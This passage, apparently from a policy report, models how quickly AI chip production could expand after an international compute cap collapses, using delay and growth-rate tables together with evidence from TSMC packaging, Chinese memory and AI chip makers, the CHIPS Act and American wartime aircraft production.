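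Total output rises much less. The first nine months contribute 9 × K0 and the next fifteen about 25.6 × K0, for a total of 34.6 × K0. Without expansion, the industry would have made 24 × K0 in the same two years, so expansion multiplies total output by only 1.4. Multiplying 24 × K0 by 2.7 would overstate the number of chips by 86%.

The next table varies both inputs. The first figure in each cell is monthly output after 24 months as a multiple of K0, and the figure in brackets is total output compared with no expansion. A growth factor of 1.5 is typical of leading-edge wafers in 2025, and 3 is near the top of the range for packaging in 2024.

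| Delay | g = 1.5 | g = 2.2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 (1.4) | 4.0 (2.0) | 6.8 (2.8) |
| 9 months | 1.7 (1.2) | 2.7 (1.4) | 3.9 (1.7) |
| 18 months | 1.2 (1.03) | 1.5 (1.06) | 1.7 (1.08) |

With a delay of 18 months, doubling the growth rate g from 1.5 to 3 adds only 5% to the chips made in two years. Halving the delay to nine months while keeping g at 2.2 adds 36%. A forecast of about two years therefore warrants more effort on the delay than on the growth rate, though the growth rate matters more over five years.

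L runs until the first extra finished chips, so it includes the eight weeks of packaging.

The model should also project each stage separately. Suppose packaging can support 100,000 chips a month when the cap ends and memory can support 120,000. Both stay level for nine months, and then packaging grows by a factor of 2.2 a year and memory by 1.4, the wafer capacity growth that HBM producers planned for 2025. Memory becomes the bottleneck in about month 14. By month 24, packaging can support 268,000 chips a month but memory only 183,000, so a projection based on packaging alone would be 47% too high.

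The main limit on AI computing can also shift away from chip production. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, judges that power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production is becoming the tightest one in 2026. After a long cap on chip production, there might be plenty of data centres with power and room for new chips. A cap on using chips but not on making them could leave more chips than data centres could run.

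### Proportional and additive growth

The model above assumes that a large industry adds more capacity in a year than a small one. An additive model assumes that the industry adds the same amount each year whatever its size:

K(t) = K0 + a × (t − L) / 12

Here a is the capacity added per year. TSMC added an average of 27,750 wafers per month of CoWoS capacity each year in 2024 and 2025, so 30,000 is a reasonable round value for a. The delay in the table stays at nine months.

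| Starting capacity (wafers per month) | Type of growth | Capacity after 24 months | Total wafers in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2 times a year | 27,000 | 346,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 more each year | 47,500 | 521,000 |
| 70,000 | 2.2 times a year | 188,000 | 2.42 million |
| 70,000 | 30,000 more each year | 107,500 | 1.96 million |

If starting capacity (K0) is below about 22,000 wafers per month, the additive model predicts higher capacity after two years than the proportional model does. The choice of model therefore matters most after a strict production cap, when K0 would be low. If K0 = 0, the proportional model predicts that output will stay at zero forever, which can't be right, because TSMC once had no CoWoS lines.

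The record from 2023 to 2025 can't show which model is better because it has only three year-end figures, each with a range. Epoch AI's ranges allow capacities of 15,000, 40,000 and 65,000, which rise by 25,000 a year. They also allow capacities of 16,000, 35,000 and 75,000, which rise by a factor of 2.2 and then 2.1.

Forecasts for later years do not settle the question either. The larger addition expected for 2026 fits the proportional model, but a second addition of about 65,000 wafers per month in 2027 would fit the additive one. If the industry could add 65,000 wafers per month of capacity each year after a cap, capacity would grow from 10,000 to about 91,000 in 24 months.

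TSMC's capacity only grew in these years, so even a longer commercial record would omit the most important case, growth after a cap. Capacity would then grow by a roughly fixed amount each year if toolmakers had stayed busy with orders for phones and PCs, and more in proportion to its existing size if trained staff were scarce. The toolmakers might also have shrunk along with their customers, and then even a projected increase of 30,000 a year would be too high.

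A forecaster should run both models and report the range. For someone worried about a rapid breakout, the higher result is the cautious one.

### What a long cap would change

The growth from 2023 to 2025 came from companies with experienced staff, current designs and busy suppliers. Most of that could be different after a cap of five or ten years, with some changes speeding up expansion and others slowing it.

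| Change during the cap | First extra chips | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff leave | Later | Slower |
| Toolmakers close lines or shrink | Later | Slower |
| Chip designs stay the same | Sooner, if matching production lines survive | Less computing power per chip |
| Owners store finished chips, dies or memory | Sooner | Little effect |
| Companies know when demand will return | Sooner | Faster, if toolmakers expand early |

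Old designs could speed up a restart because engineers would already know how to make the chips, but only on the process the chips were designed for. If owners had converted the production lines for that process to a newer one, chipmakers would have to redesign the chips or convert the lines back, and either would lengthen L.

Stored chips add to supply immediately but don't raise K0. Under MIRI's draft, surplus and broken chips would count as working chips until inspectors certified their destruction, making it harder to build a large secret store from declared stock. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the stock outside the treaty to shrink as chips break down with use and become obsolete.

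That decline might be slower than it is today. Chips that owners had switched off would wear out more slowly. They would also take longer to become obsolete if the treaty had stopped research into better ones, since a six-year-old accelerator is a poor buy only when much faster ones are available. A forecast that assumes the existing stock disappears within the usual few years under a cap could therefore underestimate how many chips remain.

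Chipmakers produce more when they know in advance that demand is coming, and a treaty's design can give them that notice. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a limit on training that lasts five years, can be extended by two, and allows a country to withdraw early with four months' notice. Finke warns that developers confident the agreement would not be renewed could use the time before it expired to prepare.

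If companies may order tools and clear factory space during the notice period, the notice reduces the delay that follows. Four months' notice would cut L from nine months to five. With g at 2.2, total output in the first two years would then be 1.8 times what it would have been without expansion, up from 1.4. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice. Notice that long would remove the nine-month delay unless a compute treaty also banned preparations.

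Under MIRI's draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to spend the 12-month notice period helping the others neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could help it build superintelligence. If it complied, it would leave with a smaller stock of chips and perhaps a lower K0. A country planning a breakout has reason not to comply, so the rule offers more protection against an orderly withdrawal than against a sudden one.

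These changes can be combined into two cases, both starting from 10,000 packaging wafers per month. If a neglected industry needs 18 months to add any capacity and then grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, it reaches only about 12,000 after two years. A prepared industry that needs three months and then grows by a factor of 2.2 a year reaches about 40,000. The inputs are judgements rather than measurements, but the gap shows how much later capacity depends on what happens during the cap.

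### How chip production affects breakout time

Breakout time depends on the chips a country already has as well as those it can make. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, in about 12 days. A country that kept a large data centre through the cap could therefore start a forbidden run straight away, without new chip factories.

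New production matters only when a project needs more computing than the existing stock can supply quickly. Suppose the world has 20 million chips and makes 5 million a year, just enough to replace those that wear out. After the cap collapses, output stays flat for nine months (L = 9) and then grows 2.2-fold a year (g = 2.2). Expansion adds about 130,000 chips by the end of the first year, less than 1% of the original stock. The total added reaches 4.4 million, or 22%, after two years and almost 20 million after three, nearly doubling the stock.

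The same assumptions show how much expansion shortens a breakout. The first column gives the time a project would take with the original 20 million chips, and the second gives the time if the project also used each extra chip as soon as it arrived.

| Time with a constant stock | Time with expansion | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 24 months | 23 months | 1 month |
| 36 months | 32 months | 4 months |
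| 60 months | 43 months | 17 months |
| 120 months | 56 months | 64 months |

The calculation assumes that new chips are no faster than old ones and that the work divides perfectly among them. It still shows why production limits do little for an agreement that aims for a few months' warning but are essential for one that aims for many years.

A proposal published in September 2026 falls between the two. It would keep breakout time at two to three years, a target modeled on the former nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal's target is longer because estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a planned three years might turn out to be one. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or by permitting only weaker AI models as a starting point.

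In the example, expansion shortens a breakout time of two to three years by one to four months, which is a modest loss if the replacement limit has held. If factories had kept running at the 26 million chips a year forecast for 2027, they would add more chips in the first year than the whole original stock, even without expanding. Expansion would add fewer than a million more. For a target of two or three years, the output allowed during the cap therefore matters more than how fast factories could grow afterwards.

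Production matters most if countries have destroyed their existing chips. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in place may make breakout too quick for other countries to stop. If governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, they estimate that rebuilding the infrastructure might take "a decade or more". That is plausible for a single country that has to recreate lithography, memory and packaging by itself. But TSMC takes three to five years to bring a leading-edge fab from ground-breaking to full output, so the estimate looks long for a group of countries that still had the engineers and toolmakers.

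Better algorithms could shorten a breakout more than new factories do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If research returned to that pace when the cap ended, a training run that would have taken the existing stock of chips three years would take it only one year if started 12 months later. New factories would have added less than 1% to the stock over those 12 months. MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms for this reason, and an estimate of breakout time based only on chips will be too long if such research has continued in secret.

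## Adjusting the projection for state-directed expansion

The projections assume that companies expand chip production for profit. If the collapse of a cap set off a race, a government might order expansion regardless of profit. A government with access to the whole supply chain would probably start expanding sooner than TSMC did in 2023 and increase production somewhat faster. If the collapse also cut the government off from foreign suppliers, it would probably make far fewer chips than the commercial industry does. These are inferences from one wartime programme and from state-backed chip projects since 2020.

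### What a government can speed up

| Part of the delay | What a government can do | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising demand and deciding | Approve a plan before the cap ends | Very little |
| Fear of a glut | Promise to buy the output or cover losses | Very little |
| Finance | Pay for plants directly | The government's own reviews |
| Permits | Waive them | Power and water connections |
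| Access to tools and staff | Put AI chips first in the queue | The total number available |
| Tool production | Pay toolmakers to expand early | Toolmakers' suppliers and training |
| Process learning | Pay for production at low yields | Finding and fixing defects |
| Qualification | Accept weaker products | Testing and redesign |

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, shows that state funding can sustain a chipmaker through years of losses that few private investors would have accepted. The city of Hefei provided about 80% of the funds for its first phase in 2016, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). CXMT made its first annual profit only in 2025 and still carried accumulated losses of about RMB 36.65 billion, roughly $5 billion.

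Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add 85,000 DRAM wafers per month in 2026, compared with 60,000 at SK Hynix, 30,000 at Micron and 15,000 at Samsung. CXMT's capacity would grow by a factor of 1.3, and its rivals' by 1.1 or less. State support is only part of the reason, since CXMT's operating margin had reached about 70% by early 2026 and any company would want to expand at that margin. Wang and colleagues also doubt that CXMT could go much faster, because fabs take a long time to build.

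Giving some buyers priority for tools takes those tools from other buyers and leaves the total supply unchanged. Suppose half of the 65 EUV machines that ASML can make in 2026 would normally go to leading-edge logic. A government that sent all 65 to logic would double the number of new machines it receives but leave none for memory makers. Since memory was already scarce, chip output might not rise at all.

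Experience with a manufacturing process is harder to buy. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Huawei accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC takes about three months at similar nodes. Forecasters should add a similar gap to the delay whenever new producers replace experienced ones.

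A government can relax qualification more easily, but that doesn't fix defects in the chips. CXMT's DDR5 memory failed at sub-zero temperatures, and the company had to redesign it and make new masks, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*. A government could have accepted the original chips for heated data centres, but equipment that runs in sub-zero temperatures would still have needed the redesigned ones.

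### American aircraft production in the Second World War

The United States spent almost $45 billion on military aircraft between 1940 and 1945. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a collection of official statistics, gives the number of aircraft the government accepted from factories each year.

| Year | Military aircraft | Multiple of previous year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 13,417 |
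| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 28,230 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 37,758 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 9,839 |

Wartime output rose almost 16-fold in four years, or by a factor of 2.0 a year. If TSMC reaches 200,000 CoWoS wafers per month at the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown almost 14-fold in four years, or by a factor of 1.9 a year. Commercial expansion in packaging would then be nearly as fast as this wartime programme. A government might have more room to speed up wafer and memory production, since leading-edge wafer output grew by a factor of only 1.5 in 2025 and HBM producers planned to expand their wafer capacity by a factor of 1.4.

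The wartime growth rate depends on what the analyst counts. Measured by weight, output rose 45-fold from 1940 to 1944, or 2.6-fold a year, partly because the planes became much larger. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes for 1939 and 96,318 aircraft for 1944, a 105-fold increase, or 2.5-fold a year. The 1939 figure may leave out trainers, which made up almost half of the 1940 total, so the two counts may not be comparable.

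Extending the early growth rate would also be wrong. From 1940 to 1942, aircraft output grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Two more years at that rate would have produced about 377,000 aircraft in 1944, four times the actual number. Some of the slowdown was deliberate, since the munitions programme had passed its peak and factories were making fewer trainers and more heavy bombers.

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, attributes the increase mainly to new production methods. Before the war, companies built planes largely by hand. Moving assembly lines let them hire unskilled workers, and Boeing's Seattle plant cut the labour needed to build a B-17 bomber from 35,400 hours to 18,600 in one year. Chipmakers cannot repeat that gain, because their factories are already highly automated.

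Shortages slowed the programme even though it had priority and money. Manufacturers lacked machine tools until about the end of 1942, more than two years after the expansion began. A plant in Omaha that was due to have all its tools by January 1942 had only half of them. Aluminium was short until the summer of 1943, partly because some companies hoarded it. The five largest airframe makers grew from an average of 3,500 employees to more than 100,000 in five years and struggled to find enough managers.

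These shortages would probably be harder to overcome in chipmaking. EUV machines are more complex than wartime machine tools, and only one company makes them. Car makers could convert to building aircraft, although Ford's Willow Run plant started later than most. Almost no factory outside the chip industry could convert to making leading-edge wafers. The wartime government also kept assembly lines moving by sending finished planes to special centres for changes. Chipmakers couldn't do the same because a chip's wiring can't be changed once it is finished.

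The programme also shows the danger of setting targets for finished products. Under pressure to deliver complete planes, the government and manufacturers neglected spare parts. In May 1941, on average 30% of one fighter group's planes were out of service because it lacked parts. A government that counted only finished chips might neglect spare parts for its fab machines.

### When the supply chain splits

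The wartime United States had most of the aircraft industry it needed on its own territory, but no country is in that position with AI chips.

| Stage | Largest share | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% | ASML, Netherlands |
| Leading-edge logic | 92% | Taiwan |
| CoWoS packaging | about 90% | TSMC, Taiwan |
| HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | 83% | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea |

The first three figures come from *Artificial Intelligence*. The logic figure relies on research that predates TSMC's Arizona fab, so it is probably a little too high. The memory figure is the sum of two shares from Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Micron, an American company, held another 18%.

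If an agreement collapsed and countries stopped trading chip parts, each government would control only the production stages on its own territory or its allies'. A government without packaging or memory would lose output as soon as its stocks ran out. Losing access to ASML would do less damage at first, because fabs could keep using the machines they had, but it would limit growth and eventually make repairs difficult.

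A country's scarcest stage sets its starting output, K0:

national K0 = the smallest of (country's share of a stage × chips that stage can support worldwide)

Suppose the world's packaging can support 100,000 AI chips a month and its memory 120,000. AI chips use about a tenth of leading-edge wafers, so if every wafer went to AI, logic could support about 1 million a month. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (Noor, Kottur and colleagues, 2023) puts the American share of advanced packaging at 3%. The table uses that figure, along with 18% for American memory and an assumed 5% for American logic.

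| Countries working together | Packaging | Memory | Logic | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,000 | 21,600 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| United States and South Korea | 3,000 | 120,000 | At least 50,000 | 3,000 |
| United States and Taiwan | 93,000 | 21,600 | 970,000 | 21,600 |
| All three | 93,000 | 120,000 | 970,000 | 93,000 |

These numbers are rough because the packaging share is from 2023 and covers more than CoWoS, the memory shares are based on company headquarters instead of factory locations, and South Korea's own packaging is left out. But they show that South Korea's memory would add nothing until the United States also had packaging. The scarcest American stage supports 3% of world capacity, so it would be an error to multiply the three American shares together, which gives 0.03%.

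The outlook for the United States also looks less bleak than its share of logic production suggests. A country with 5% of leading-edge wafers could supply half of the world's AI chip output if it stopped making chips for phones and PCs. It would first need packaging capacity, which is also the quickest stage of production to build.

### Subsidised fabs in the United States

In August 2022 the CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for chip plants in the United States. The Commerce Department opened applications in February 2023, signed its first preliminary agreement in December and announced its first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the law passed. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes several projects that fell behind schedule.

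| Plant | First planned opening | Later date | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 (announced December 2023) | Possibly late subsidies |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | Moved to 2025, then opened in Q4 2024 | Too few skilled installers |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Uncertain subsidies, among others |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Q3 2030 | Labour |

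Government subsidies caused some of the delay, because companies waited to learn how much they would get. But the promise of subsidies could also speed up expansion. The Congressional Research Service cites research that found chip companies hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, more than a year before the law passed. Both effects suggest that a government should settle its subsidy terms before it needs the chips.

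Congress waited until 2024 to exempt some subsidised plants from environmental and historic-preservation reviews. A government preparing for the end of a cap could pass such an exemption in advance. Labour problems were harder to solve, as unions in Arizona resisted TSMC's plan to bring workers from Taiwan until the two sides reached an agreement in December 2023. In a race, a government could admit foreign installers at once, but only if their own country let them leave.

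The Congressional Research Service picked projects that had changed their schedules, so its examples make the programme look slower than it was. GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025), an audit for Congress, covers all 40 funded projects. By July 2025 the government had certified one as complete, the first Arizona fab. Companies expected to finish 15 by the end of 2027 and 27 by the end of 2028, so the median project would finish about six years after the law passed.

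This programme is a weak test of what a government could do in a race. The US government left the companies in charge and paid only a small part of the cost, covering less than 13% of Samsung's planned investment and less than 4% of TSMC's. The programme also aimed to bring production to the United States, and building the same plants in Taiwan might have been faster. Its record is better evidence of the delays governments add than of the most they could achieve.

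### China's AI chips and memory

China is a closer match for a government cut off from part of the supply chain. American export controls keep it from buying EUV machines and the most advanced HBM, and its government strongly supports domestic production.

Huawei's chip output has kept up with forecasts. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI later put 2025 production at about 800,000, though its estimate may rely on some of the same data. It expects 1.5 million in 2026. On these figures, output grew by a factor of about 1.6 in 2025 and is expected to grow by a factor of about 1.9 in 2026.

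Much of that growth came from foreign parts. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million computing dies made at TSMC, and Chinese companies had stored over 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 forecast by the memory each chip uses.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
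| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM. Huawei's growth from 2024 to 2026 would therefore mostly reflect how fast it used up its stocks and designed around the shortage, rather than how fast Chinese manufacturing grew. The redesign still shows that a determined producer can avoid a bottleneck by accepting lower performance. Half of the 2026 chips use memory that China can make in quantity, but those chips have half the memory bandwidth of the older model.

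Domestic memory has missed its dates.

| CXMT product | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5, volume production | May or June 2025 | Moved to late 2025 |
| HBM3, large-scale production | 2026 | Reported in April 2026 as unlikely that year |
| HBM3E, limited production | By the end of 2026 | Samples with customers in October |

DigiTimes reported CXMT's HBM3 plan in October 2025, and *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* (Tsai) reported the delay six months later. CXMT may have shifted its effort to the newer HBM3E. According to The Investor, CXMT plans to expand HBM3E production in 2027. But as of 25 November 2026, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026.

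CXMT's decision to go ahead with HBM3E shows how a severe shortage lowers standards. Reuters reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers per month to HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. At a yield of 25%, those 30,000 wafers would produce as much usable memory as about 11,000 of SK Hynix's, so counting wafers alone would make the supply look nearly three times as large as it is.

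Wang and colleagues expect 55,000 wafers per month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. They assume that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM, even though ordinary DRAM was more profitable in 2026. Their forecast illustrates how a state could expand production despite weaker commercial incentives. Lack of EUV could slow later progress, since newer generations of DRAM will become extremely difficult to make without it, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*

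Logic wafers have been a looser limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, growing about 1.3 times a year. In its main scenario, Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 wafers per month, so Huawei could expand by taking wafers from other products.

Epoch AI also projects that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make 240,000 chips in 2026, equal to about 120,000 H100s in computing power, and the equivalent of around 1 million H100s in 2028. Its output would grow 2.9 times a year, faster than Nvidia's, but would be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei could smuggle in ten times as much HBM as China supplied, that figure would rise to about 11%, though Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Over two years, access to foreign memory matters more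 for Huawei's output than any likely growth rate.

### Changing the delay and the growth rate

A forecaster should change K0, the delay (L) and the yearly growth multiple (g) separately, because a government affects each differently. The next table starts from the commercial projection (a nine-month delay and growth of 2.2 times a year) for a world that can make 100,000 AI chips a month when the cap ends.

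| Case | K0 | L (months) | g | Monthly output after 24 months | Total in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, full supply chain | 100,000 | 9 | 2.2 | 268,000 | 3.5 million |
| State, shorter delay only | 100,000 | 6 | 2.2 | 326,000 | 4.0 million |
| State, faster growth only | 100,000 | 9 | 2.5 | 314,000 | 3.7 million |
| State, both changes | 100,000 | 6 | 2.5 | 395,000 | 4.5 million |
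| State, slow funding | 100,000 | 15 | 2.2 | 181,000 | 2.7 million |
| State, national part only | 3,000 | 12 | 3 | 9,000 | 102,000 |

An effective government with the full supply chain makes 29% more chips in two years than the commercial industry. The shorter delay alone adds 17%, and the faster growth alone adds 7%. A government that makes companies wait for its money produces 21% fewer chips than the commercial industry. A government with only the national part of the supply chain makes about 3% as many chips as the commercial industry, even though its output grows faster.

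Most of the changed inputs are judgements.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| 6-month delay | Judgement: an immediate decision saves about 1.5 months, and priority for tools saves as much again |
| Growth of 2.5 | Judgement: between TSMC's 2.2 and the 2.8 of aircraft production from 1940 to 1942 |
| 15-month delay | Judgement: six extra months for funding, far less than the CHIPS Act took |
| K0 of 3,000 | Rough calculation from the American share of packaging |
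| 12-month delay | Judgement: three extra months for inexperienced producers |
| Growth of 3 | Rounded from Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei with Chinese HBM |

The national case depends heavily on the type of growth assumed because it starts from such low output. CXMT's planned increase of 25,000 HBM wafers per month in 2026 equals about 7% of the capacity the three large producers planned to have at the end of 2025. If a national supply chain added 7% of the world's starting output each year, or 7,000 chips a month, it would reach 10,000 after two years, close to the 9,000 in the table. At CXMT's yields, the same effort would bring it to only about 5,000.

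At growth of three times a year, the national supply chain would reach 100,000 chips a month after about four years. That would be a 33-fold increase, twice the increase American aircraft makers achieved between 1940 and 1944, so four years is probably too optimistic. One failed qualification could also eliminate most of the gain. If it delayed the first usable memory from 12 months to 24, the country would make 72,000 chips in the first two years, and its monthly output would not have grown by the end of them.
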